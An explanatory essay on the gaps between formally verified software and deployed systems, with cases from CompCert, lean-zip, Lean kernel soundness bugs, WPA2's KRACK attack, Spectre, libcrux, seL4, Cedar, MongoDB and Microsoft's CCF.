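"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. The first wrong result from CompCert came from a function that returns the value of −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the function should return 1. CompCert returned 0, which is the answer if the compiler converts the numbers to unsigned, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in an unproved part of the front end, which reads the source code. Partly in response, CompCert's main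 developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction reserves memory using a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such a number, and it did.

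Csmith found errors in the middle end, the stage that optimizes the program, of every other compiler tested, but found none in CompCert's, where proofs cover the optimizations. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong results, after about six CPU-years of trying.

This is strong evidence because Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith mainly to find errors in the middle end. It had found 49 middle-end errors in GCC and 75 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. But at the time Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the result does not extend to those.

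### A compression library with a round-trip theorem

Lean is a programming language that is also a proof assistant, so people can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language. In one recent demonstration, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that for any data d smaller than 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) and any compression level ℓ,

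decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

Slides from Lean (2026) give a later version without the fixed limit. The user chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data up to that size.

This theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, not a file that is damaged or that an attacker has made to cause trouble. It would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing, which is one reason lean-zip also needs its proofs about the compression format and checksums.

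*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude agent was asked to find errors in lean-zip. The agent's copy had no theorems or documentation, because it might give up if it learned that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

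It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates this sum with 64-bit integers, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value they can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, much as the midpoint sum did in binary search. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, overwriting whatever is stored after them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the bug.

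The agent also crashed lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser requests as much memory as the header specifies without first checking that size against the size of the file, as the ordinary unzip program does. If a tiny file's header specifies several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. Lean-zip's developers had not proved any theorems about the parser. The same check in the parser would also have stopped the malicious ZIP file from reaching the runtime error, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to that error.

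The theorems may explain less of the verified code's clean result than they appear to. The fuzzers mostly tested for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. When Claude assessed the code, it credited Lean's type system. Csmith's failure to find errors in CompCert's optimizer is better evidence for the value of proofs, because Csmith checked for wrong answers, which CompCert's theorem rules out.

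Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News objected to the article's title. One argued that it suggests a flaw in the proof, although no one had found an error in the proven code. Another pointed out that the theorem still holds once the developers fix the runtime and the parser. The author replied that it is fair to test the whole binary, because someone who loses their bitcoins to a buffer overflow will not care that the bug was in the runtime.

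The objectors are right about the theorem, but the title was fairer than they allowed, given how people promoted lean-zip. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had announced that an AI "proved the code correct", and presented a theorem about two functions alongside that claim. Someone who opens a ZIP file with lean-zip also uses the parser and the runtime, and an attacker can target whichever part is weakest. People would have had much less to argue about if the announcement had stated which parts had theorems.

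### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The errors in lean-zip left its theorems true. An error in a proof tool can be worse, because it may make a false theorem look proved. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short, invalid Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's editor marked it with the blue ticks that indicate an accepted proof.

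Lean can work out what a program returns in two ways. It can apply the program's definition step by step, while its proof checker, the kernel, checks the reasoning. Or it can use a faster method, native evaluation, which compiles and runs the program, then adds the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses a text function for which the two methods gave different answers. When asked for one byte of text from an extremely distant position, the definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

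Lean's kernel correctly accepted a valid deduction from a false axiom, which came from compiled code that did not match its definition. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report, and fixing the remaining mismatch took five days.

Readers can detect this kind of false proof by having Lean list the axioms a theorem uses. Most proofs use at most three standard axioms, but this one also used an axiom from native evaluation. Independent proof checkers also help, but they cannot confirm the extra axiom because they lack Lean's compiler. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore advises people who need an independent check to avoid native evaluation.

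Two months earlier, the kernel itself had accepted a false proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes how Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check part of a type definition. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that this proof used no axioms, so this time the list of axioms did not reveal the problem.

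The false Collatz proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel had missed, but the week-old version in use had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. A second checker therefore adds much less protection if it shares code or design with the first.

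At the end of July, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several in a postmortem. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all the ones the system found. These errors came from a deliberate search, not from a published false proof, but they show that a second checker can catch errors that the first one misses.

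Lean's guide recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs one or more checkers on it, and confirms that it proves that theorem. The result still depends on Lean's logic being sound, on comparator and its isolation working correctly, and on no error affecting every checker used. Comparator also can't tell whether the user wrote down the right theorem. The release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list two kernel errors that could have misled people who used comparator with the kernel as the only checker.

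Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional checkers, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. But con-leche is a Lean program, so it relies on Lean's compiler and on the runtime where the fuzzers had found the overflow. Lean's developers therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the Rust version refines con-leche's checking algorithm. An error in Lean's runtime is unlikely to be in Rust's too, so running both checkers gives a user good protection against an error in either runtime. Con-leche is fast enough to check Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds.

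People do not always run such checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated Lean code needs before readers can rely on it.

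## What happens when the formal model or the translation is wrong?

Most of the errors that testers found in verified systems were in code that no theorem covered. A failure is more confusing when a valid theorem covers the component that failed. The theorem is still true, but it is about a formal model that differs from the deployed system.

### Installing a Wi-Fi key twice

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Each sends the other a new random number, then computes a session key from both numbers and a secret they already share, such as the Wi-Fi password. When the laptop receives message 3 from the router, it starts using the key and sends message 4 to confirm this.

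Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) explain in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* that the standard separates deriving a key from installing it. A device knows the key once it has derived it, but can encrypt with it only after installing it. Installing the key also sets a counter, the nonce, to 0. The nonce goes up by one with every encrypted message, so that no two messages use the same key with the same nonce.

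Repeating a nonce is dangerous because of how the encryption works. In outline, the device uses the key and the nonce to generate a stream of random-looking bits, k, and flips the bits of the message m wherever k has a 1. Cryptographers write the result as m ⊕ k. If two messages use the same stream, an attacker who has recorded both can combine them:

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess the first message can read the second.

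In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues published proof sketches for the main parts of the handshake. According to Vanhoef's conference slides (2017), researchers had proved by the time of the attack that the session key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption protocol is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

Then Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), showed how to make a laptop reuse its nonces. In the attack, known as KRACK, the attacker must be able to intercept messages between the laptop and the router. The laptop receives message 3, installs the key and sends message 4, which the attacker blocks. The router gets no reply, so it sends message 3 again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the nonce to 0, so it encrypts its next messages with streams it has already used. The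 attacker can decrypt traffic and replay old messages. With one of WPA2's three encryption options, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

The attacker never learns the session key, so the theorem that it stays secret is still true. The encryption proof also holds, because it applies only when nonces do not repeat. Neither proof covered how often a device installs the key, although the encryption proof depended on it. Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) stresses how much definitions matter in formal analysis.

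The first repairs were justified by informal arguments. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both their own countermeasure and the one in the revised standard, partly by combining handshake messages with messages from a power-saving mode. They concluded that someone should model the standard formally.

Cremers and colleagues did so with Tamarin, a tool that analyzes protocols against an attacker who controls the whole network. They modeled key installation, nonces, repeated messages and the power-saving mode. They also had to let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, because Tamarin models traditionally assume perfect cryptography, in which an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. Under that assumption, resetting the nonce to 0 in the model would do no harm. With the stronger attacker, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks. They proved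 that, with certain countermeasures added, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

Their proof is about the design of WPA2, so it cannot rule out errors in devices that depart from that design. Green describes how replaying message 3 of the handshake to Android 6 made it install an all-zero key. Vanhoef and Piessens found devices that reused the handshake's random numbers.

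### What the seL4 proofs assume about hardware

The verified kernel seL4 has much more detailed proofs, but they too rest on assumptions. Apart from assembly code, boot code and direct memory access by devices, the seL4 website names the machine interface and the hardware. These last two come to roughly three assumptions:

- The processor carries out instructions as its documentation describes.
- The kernel correctly manages the translation lookaside buffer, a small store of recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. With an outdated entry, a program could still reach memory that the kernel had taken away from it.
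- The kernel handles the caches correctly.

The seL4 developers say faults may remain in the manually reviewed code that handles the translation buffer and the caches. They don't see this as a limit of the method, because at least two research groups have verified code of this kind.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that contradicted a general assumption in many security arguments. Those arguments treated a processor as a machine whose instructions affect only registers and memory, so an instruction that the processor started and then canceled would have no effect.

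Modern processors run instructions before determining whether the program will need them. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list before reading the entry there. The processor may predict that the check will succeed, read past the end of the list, and use the secret value there to choose another memory location to read. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor restores its registers, but the contents of the second location remain in the cache, so reading it again takes less time. An attacker can time reads from several locations to work out which one was cached, and from that the secret. This attack is one form of Spectre. Meltdown let a program read the kernel's memory in a similar way, because the affected processors passed a forbidden value to later instructions before acting on the failed permission check.

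Spectre does not refute seL4's correctness theorem. To do that, someone would have to show the kernel doing something its specification forbids, on hardware that meets the theorem's assumptions. But with Spectre, after the processor cancels the wrongly guessed instructions, the registers and memory contain exactly what the model predicts. The kernel also has a theorem about information leaks, but it covers leaks through registers and memory, not through timing. Many people had inferred from such theorems that a program cannot find out what is in memory it cannot read, and Spectre and Meltdown disproved this.

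### A wrong constant in a specification

The formal models of WPA2 and the processor were incomplete. A specification can also be complete but incorrect, as a dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux shows. Cryspen, a company that specializes in verified cryptography, develops libcrux, and Firefox and OpenSSH both use it (Bernstein, 2026, *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*).

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

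One of the four concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. To keep messages short, the sender compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits each. The recipient decompresses a value y by multiplying it by 3,329 / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Integer division always rounds down, so programmers add half the divisor first:

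decompress(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That number is right for compression, where the divisor is 3,329 and half of it rounds down to 1,664. With d = 10 and y = 1, the correct result is (3,329 + 512) / 1,024, which rounds down to 3, but the specification gives (3,329 + 1,664) / 1,024, which rounds down to 4. With d = 1, the specification turns 0 into 832.

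Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) states that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for all five values of d it lists. This is true for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10. But for d = 11, the two constants differ by 640 and the divisor is 2,048, so the results agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

The program itself used the correct formula. Nobody noticed that it disagreed with the specification because Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool, F*, accept the proof connecting the two without checking it. If F* had checked the proof, it would have failed, because the program computes 3 where the specification requires 4, and the developers would have had to find out why. So Symbolic Software seems mistaken in arguing that even finished proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition.

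Two of the other errors are also in ML-KEM. One is a missing conversion step in its specification for encryption, and the other is a lemma (a smaller theorem used in a larger proof) that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes the fourth error, which is in the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The definition of multiplication in those proofs computes x · x instead of x · y.

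The multiplication error could in principle do the most damage. The same file contains axioms that describe multiplication correctly, so 3 × 4 is 9 by the definition and 12 by an axiom. A contradiction like that makes it possible to prove anything, as the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. However, the automatic prover uses only the axioms, not the faulty definition. Symbolic Software does not show that any of Cryspen's proofs used the contradiction, and it reports no wrong output from the running program for any of the four errors.

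### Cryspen's reply

Symbolic Software published its first findings on 5 February 2026. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He argued that formal verification can remove whole classes of bugs from large parts of a library, which lets reviewers concentrate on the rest, but that a library with proofs can still have bugs.

Bhargavan's main example was HACL*, an older verified library he had worked on. It has 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C code. He stressed that a proof about the F* code is not an unconditional proof about the deployed program, because users still have to trust F*, the compilers and the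 system libraries.

Bhargavan wrote that libcrux's guarantees extend only to the verified modules, which the repository documents. Users must also trust the Rust compiler, F* and hax, the tool that translates Rust for F*. Cryspen tests the library on only a few common platforms and does not prove that the compiled program is free of side channels, such as timing leaks. Bhargavan called libcrux young and advised people to talk to its developers before relying on it. He acknowledged two recent bugs, one of them his own mistake, and said both were in unverified code. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," he wrote, adding that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught. He also asked reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and be patient while it investigates.

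Symbolic Software answered the same day with the three ML-KEM errors, and added the multiplication error on 19 February. Whether these errors contradict Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" means. If it means the program, his statement is still true, because the program was right and the specifications and proofs were wrong. But Cryspen's status page listed the module with the 12-bit lemma as fully verified, while the build settings skipped its proofs by default. Bhargavan had also written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated build that checked this module's proofs. This is the most serious of its findings about the verified part, because a user who read "verified" on the status page would reasonably assume that a computer had checked the proof.

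A later bug may contradict the sentence more directly. RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) warns that libcrux's version of ML-DSA for processors with Intel's AVX2 instructions could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also created the key. The documentation for an earlier libcrux release described the AVX2 version's arithmetic as formally verified. The bug is a clear counterexample if the faulty function was part of what Cryspen had proved, but RustSec does not specify whether it was.

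Cryspen does not seem to have published another written reply. It has fixed bugs and credited Kobeissi for reporting several of them. Since February 2026, it has issued a public advisory under its *Security Policy* for any release that fixes a bug. The current libcrux documentation marks which parts have proofs and warns that the interfaces around verified code may have none.

Both sides have commercial interests. Bhargavan is a co-founder of Cryspen, which sells high-assurance software. Symbolic Software sells security audits and offers a competitor to hpke-rs and its own ML-KEM implementation. They also disagree about how Cryspen treated the reports. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked it, closed its proposed fixes, and later merged them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. This has little effect on the evidence about the specifications, because anyone can check the wrong constant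 in the public source code.

Kobeissi found two bugs in libcrux's signature checking, both in unverified code. Bernstein, who belongs to neither company, does not count them as severe, because they do not let an attacker quickly forge signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. The blogger bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations in about 10 million runs and found no differences. This supports the view that the verified program was in better condition than its specification.

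### Translating Rust into F*

Even if the specification is correct and the proof has been checked, the proof is about the translator's output. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes using hax to prove that the Rust program computes the right result and never stops with an error. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) examines whether the translation keeps the program's meaning.

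Hax rewrites a program in 35 steps, each removing a feature of Rust, such as mutable variables. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*, hax ensures that the output of each step has the right form, but nobody has proved that the output has the same meaning as the input. Kobeissi sorts the gaps he found into three classes.

*Translation infidelity* means that the F* version behaves differently from the Rust program, for example when an integer overflows. Hax assumes that a program stops when a sum is too large. This is true of the builds that developers use for testing, but in release builds the sum normally wraps around without warning, as in binary search. F* requires a proof that no overflow can occur when the function's stated conditions hold, so the difference matters when unverified code calls a verified function with values that break those conditions. The program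 then continues with a wrong number instead of stopping.

With *unverifiable trust boundaries*, an operation is declared in F* with no description of what it computes. Hax's libraries declare 113 such operations, including bit rotation, which many ciphers use. F* therefore cannot distinguish a cipher that rotates bits by the correct amount from one that is off by one bit. Ordinary tests against published results would easily catch that mistake.

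*Specification gaming* uses features of F* that let a developer state a fact without proving it. If the fact is false, F* may accept false conclusions, much as Lean did when compiled code supplied a false axiom. This requires a careless or dishonest developer, and a reviewer can search the source code for such unproved statements.

Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the gaps, and three of them passed full verification. The programs are not bugs in libcrux. Some of the gaps only leave F* unable to prove anything about a piece of code, which is less serious than letting it prove something false. For instance, hax translated some loops in a way that prevents any conclusion about what happens inside them. This misleads only readers who assume the verification covered those loops.

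Symbolic Software thinks the loop problem needs a one-line fix and that the missing definitions could be written. Fixing other gaps, such as hax's treatment of references (Rust's way of pointing to data stored elsewhere), would require hax to start from a lower-level form of the program. The study also confirms that hax verifies simple arithmetic and loops with fixed bounds. Bhargavan had already named hax among the tools that users must trust, and Kobeissi's work makes much clearer what that trust involves.

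### A program generated from a flawed model

Running code generated from the proof tool should match the model, but it also inherits the model's mistakes. Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, found such a case in an implementation of line-point zero-knowledge (LPZK).

A zero-knowledge protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. It must also be *sound*, which here means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted. A team that included Pereira had written the implementation in EasyCrypt, a proof tool for cryptography, and generated a program in the language OCaml. The program came with machine-checked proofs that it was sound and kept the secret from the verifier.

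Both the soundness and zero-knowledge guarantees failed. Oechsner and colleagues found an attack that makes an honest verifier accept false statements, and traced it to an incorrect soundness proof. EasyCrypt had accepted this proof, so the mistake was probably in the setup of the theorem or its assumptions. The model of zero knowledge, which the developers had inherited from earlier work, was also deficient, and a verifier could recover the secret. Oechsner and colleagues also found a gap in the written proof that the EasyCrypt version was based on, though how serious it is depends on how one reads the protocol.

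These errors were worse in practice than the ones in libcrux's specifications. Cryspen's programmers had written the code separately from the specification and got it right, so a completed proof would have exposed the wrong constant in the specification. The LPZK program came from the flawed model, so comparing the two could not have exposed the flaw. Rivalry is also unlikely to explain the criticism, since Pereira helped write both the original implementation and the study.

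### Four kinds of mismatch

These cases, together with the verified data store Chapar, fall into four groups:

| Mismatch | What is wrong | Examples | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted behavior | The system does something that the model leaves out | Reinstalling a key in WPA2; cache timing in Spectre | Attacking or testing the real system |
| False assumption | The proof relies on a condition that the deployment does not meet | Chapar's reliable network | Comparing each assumption with the deployment |
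| Wrong specification | The stated requirement differs from the intended one | ML-KEM decompression; the LPZK model of zero knowledge | Trying the specification on known cases; comparing it with the standard |
| Unfaithful translation | The program and the version in the proof tool have different meanings | Integer overflow in hax | Running both versions on the same inputs; proving that the translation preserves meaning |

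Testing a specification on known cases can take very little effort. A single attempt to decompress 0 with d = 10 would have revealed Cryspen's wrong constant.

Some failures belong in two groups. KRACK is an omitted behavior for the proof about the WPA2 handshake, which did not cover key reinstallation, and a false assumption for the proof about encryption, which required nonces never to repeat. For several attacks on the handshake, *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* raises the related question of whether the implementation violated a required property or the required properties were insufficient. Programmers have to correct the device if it violated a property, but if the properties were insufficient, every device may follow the standard perfectly and somebody has to correct the standard.

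The proofs that Cryspen's build skipped do not belong in the table. A mismatch is a difference between what a theorem describes and the real system, and there is no theorem to compare until someone runs the checker on those proofs.

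## How do engineers keep a verified model and running code in agreement?

Some teams check the connection between their specification and their program every time they build or release their software, unlike Cryspen, whose build skipped the proof of that connection. The strictest checks end in a proof about the compiled program. Less demanding ones compare the model and the program on as many cases as a computer can run overnight.

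### Matching seL4's binary to its source

The original seL4 proof stopped at the C source, so users had to trust the compiler. Using the verified compiler CompCert would not have fully solved this problem. CompCert's proof and seL4's proof rely on separate formal descriptions of C, written for different proof assistants, and these could be inconsistent. CompCert also produces slower code than the ordinary compiler GCC, as Spinale (2025) notes in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein kept GCC and checked its output, an approach Pnueli and colleagues had proposed.

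The tools turn seL4's C source and its binary into the same simple form, a flowchart for each function. Each box in a flowchart assigns a value, chooses a branch or calls another function. The tools build the C flowcharts from the exact description of the program that seL4's correctness proof uses. For the binary, a decompiler uses a detailed formal model of the ARM processor to turn the machine instructions into a mathematical function, along with a proof that the instructions compute it.

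One example is a C function that averages two unsigned integers by computing (i + j) / 2. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. The checking tool assumes that both versions receive the same inputs and uses an automatic solver to search for inputs that give different results. If the solver proves that there are none, the functions match. These two match even when the sum is too large for 32 bits, because unsigned sums wrap around in C just as they do on the processor. The check therefore shows that the binary reproduces the source's overflow, but only a proof about the source can show that the overflow does no harm.

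Another example in the paper contains a mismatch, apparently a misprint. The C function should average eight numbers but divides their sum by 2, while the machine code shifts the sum by three bits, which divides it by 8. If every input is 1, the source returns 4 and the machine code returns 1, so the solver would reject this pair.

Loops are harder because the solver cannot handle an unknown number of repetitions. The tool looks for corresponding points in the C loop and the compiled loop where the two programs have matching values. It then proves by induction that this correspondence holds however many times the loop repeats. An optimizing compiler can rearrange a loop so much that no such points exist.

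At GCC's first optimization level, the tool proved a match for 234 of 260 functions, including all those that the original proof covered. It skipped the other 26, mainly because they control hardware directly. At the second level, which is standard for fast code, it matched only 145 of 225. It tried and failed to match 18 others, usually because it could not pair up the loops. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler errors. Staying at the first level makes system calls 15–20% slower.

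Users of a binary checked in this way no longer need to trust the compiler, the linker or the tool that reads C into the proof assistant. The formal description of C doesn't even have to agree with the C standard, as long as the binary does what that description requires. Users must instead trust the checking tool, its solvers and the ARM model. The step that turns decompiled functions into flowcharts has no proof, and users must still trust the loader that puts the binary into memory.

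Engineers have to repeat the check for every new binary, so the tool has to keep up with changes in the kernel and the compiler. In 2021, the seL4 team extended the check to 64-bit RISC-V processors (microkerneldude, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, 2021). By September 2025, the tool had fallen behind changes in seL4 and GCC, and Spinale was rewriting it. The new version could check proofs but not yet find them by itself.

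### Two versions of Cedar

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar's engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote the engine twice, as a formal model of about 1,700 lines in Lean and as a production version of about 15,700 lines in Rust. The team proved several theorems about the Lean model, including that a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one.

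They used *differential testing*, comparing the two versions' answers to random inputs much as Yang and colleagues compared compilers. Deploying the Lean version would have made the comparison unnecessary, but few programmers know Lean, and tracing a fault might have meant reading C code that Lean had generated. They also judged the tools for proving Rust programs correct too limited at the time.

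The test inputs have to make sense, because nonsensical ones mostly trigger error messages. Cedar's generator first makes up a schema, which lists the kinds of users and resources in an imaginary application. It then creates data that fit the schema, and finally rules and requests that refer to those data. Amazon now runs about 100 million of these comparisons a night. It releases a version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are all current, since otherwise the theorems could describe an older version than the one customers use.

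Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. Random testing found 21 more bugs in Cedar. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the Lean model, and eleven from testing the Rust code alone, for example by checking that a rule is unchanged after the program prints it and reads it back. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected "::", a valid internet address. In another case, the team dropped a feature because the model and the Rust code measured the length of text differently, an ambiguity that also affects verified versions of leftpad.

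Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed inputs that it did not produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. The most worrying was in the Rust version's implementation of "in", the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. If that check wrongly returns false for an intern, a rule that forbids members of the interns group from doing something has no effect on that intern. The theorem that forbidding rules always win does not rule out this bug, because it was proved about the Lean version.

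A night of 100 million comparisons with no disagreements would not quite bound the disagreement rate at 3 in 100 million, because that calculation assumes independent inputs and the fuzzer is designed to steer toward code it has not yet run. The mix of inputs also matters. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions in the rules were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. The team added another generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

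### Checking recorded behavior at MongoDB

Differential testing works for Cedar because each request has one correct answer. A distributed system may respond to the same requests in many acceptable ways, depending on which messages arrive first. *Trace checking* therefore records the steps a running system takes and checks whether the formal model allows that sequence. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, explains this as a test of refinement, since a single recorded run that the model forbids shows that the system does not refine the model.

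*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes a failed attempt to check MongoDB's running code against a model. MongoDB keeps copies of its data on several servers, using a protocol similar to Raft. In Raft, servers elect a leader for a numbered term, and the leader decides the order in which all servers apply changes. MongoDB had a model of part of its protocol in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the steps that may change them. The engineers made the servers log each step, merged the logs by time, and used a script to turn them into a sequence of states for TLA+'s model checker.

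Logging a server's state at a single moment took about a month to get right, because many threads change the state at once and each protects its part with locks. The recorded runs then broke the model's rules. The model had a single term number that changed for every server at once, whereas real servers receive a new term at different times. The model also never had two leaders at once, but a real system briefly can. One run failed after four steps because of a known flaw in the database, and the checker could not examine the remaining steps, which numbered more than 2,600.

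The engineers rewrote or added 252 lines of the 345-line model, which increased model-checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. They had the script adjust the logs to hide some other differences, but worried that a mistake in the script could also hide a real bug. They gave up after ten weeks. One of the five handwritten tests they tried had passed, though Davis later recalled that the traces never matched. They had written the model to explain and check a design, and the simplifications that were reasonable for that purpose made it unsuitable for comparison with real runs.

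Hirschhorn had more success with the opposite approach, generating tests from a model. In MongoDB's mobile database, since discontinued, the clients and server had to resolve conflicting edits in the same way. The clients ran C++ code, and the team was rewriting the server in Go. Hirschhorn copied the most complicated rules from the C++ code into TLA+. The model checker crashed when one user swapped two items in a list while another moved an item, and the cause was an infinite recursion in the real algorithm.

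After excluding the swap operation, he had the model checker list every possible outcome for three participants who each make one change to a three-item list. A program turned the 4,913 outcomes into tests. Together, these tests covered every branch of the C++ merging code, whereas handwritten tests covered 21% and millions of fuzzer runs covered 92%.

Each test fixes the edits and the order in which they are merged, so the program has only one possible result. Showing that the program can do what the model does is then enough to establish refinement, as in Leroy's compiler proof. The tests therefore compare the program and the model completely within set limits, but they don't cover longer lists or a second round of edits. MongoDB has since applied the method to its storage engine. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports 87,143 tests, which cover a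 model with two keys and two transactions and take about 40 minutes to generate and run.

### How Microsoft made trace checking work

Microsoft had a similar problem with CCF, a framework for cloud services that must stay trustworthy even if the cloud operator is not. CCF is about 63,000 lines of C++, and its protocol began as Raft but has changed so much that Raft's proofs no longer apply to it. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) got trace checking to work for CCF in about two engineer-months, and they describe how in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*.

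They did not need a complete record. The log omits lost messages, for example, so the checker may assume that messages were lost between any two recorded events. Where the code does in one step what the model does in two, they combined the model's steps. A run passes if the model has at least one behavior that fits everything in the log. Gaps in the log make the check less strict, because a faulty run may pass if one of the model's behaviors fills a gap with something that did not happen. Davis and colleagues had considered logging less at MongoDB but rejected the idea because they feared it would mask bugs.

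The team found six serious bugs through its verification work. It found one of them after a trace showed that the model and the code handled a rejected message differently. In the code, a leader whose message was rejected could lower its record of how much data the other server had, while in the model the record stayed the same. The team changed one line of the model to match the code, and a simulation then found a sequence of 34 states that violated a main safety property. A test based on that sequence confirmed that the real leader could treat changes as committed when they were not.

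Two other bugs show the limits of ordinary tests. Existing tests triggered one, in which a server could discard committed data, but their checks were too weak to detect it. The team merged its first fix for the other bug after it passed every test. Months later, after they had brought the model into line with the code, simulation showed that the fix was unsafe. Once the model and code agree, engineers can explore far more states in the model than in the program. Howard and colleagues explored roughly 100 million states of the model, compared with about 10,000 in end-to-end tests.

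The trace checks run whenever developers change the code, but production builds leave out the logging they rely on, so a passing check is evidence only about test runs.

### Raft implementations that broke Raft's rules

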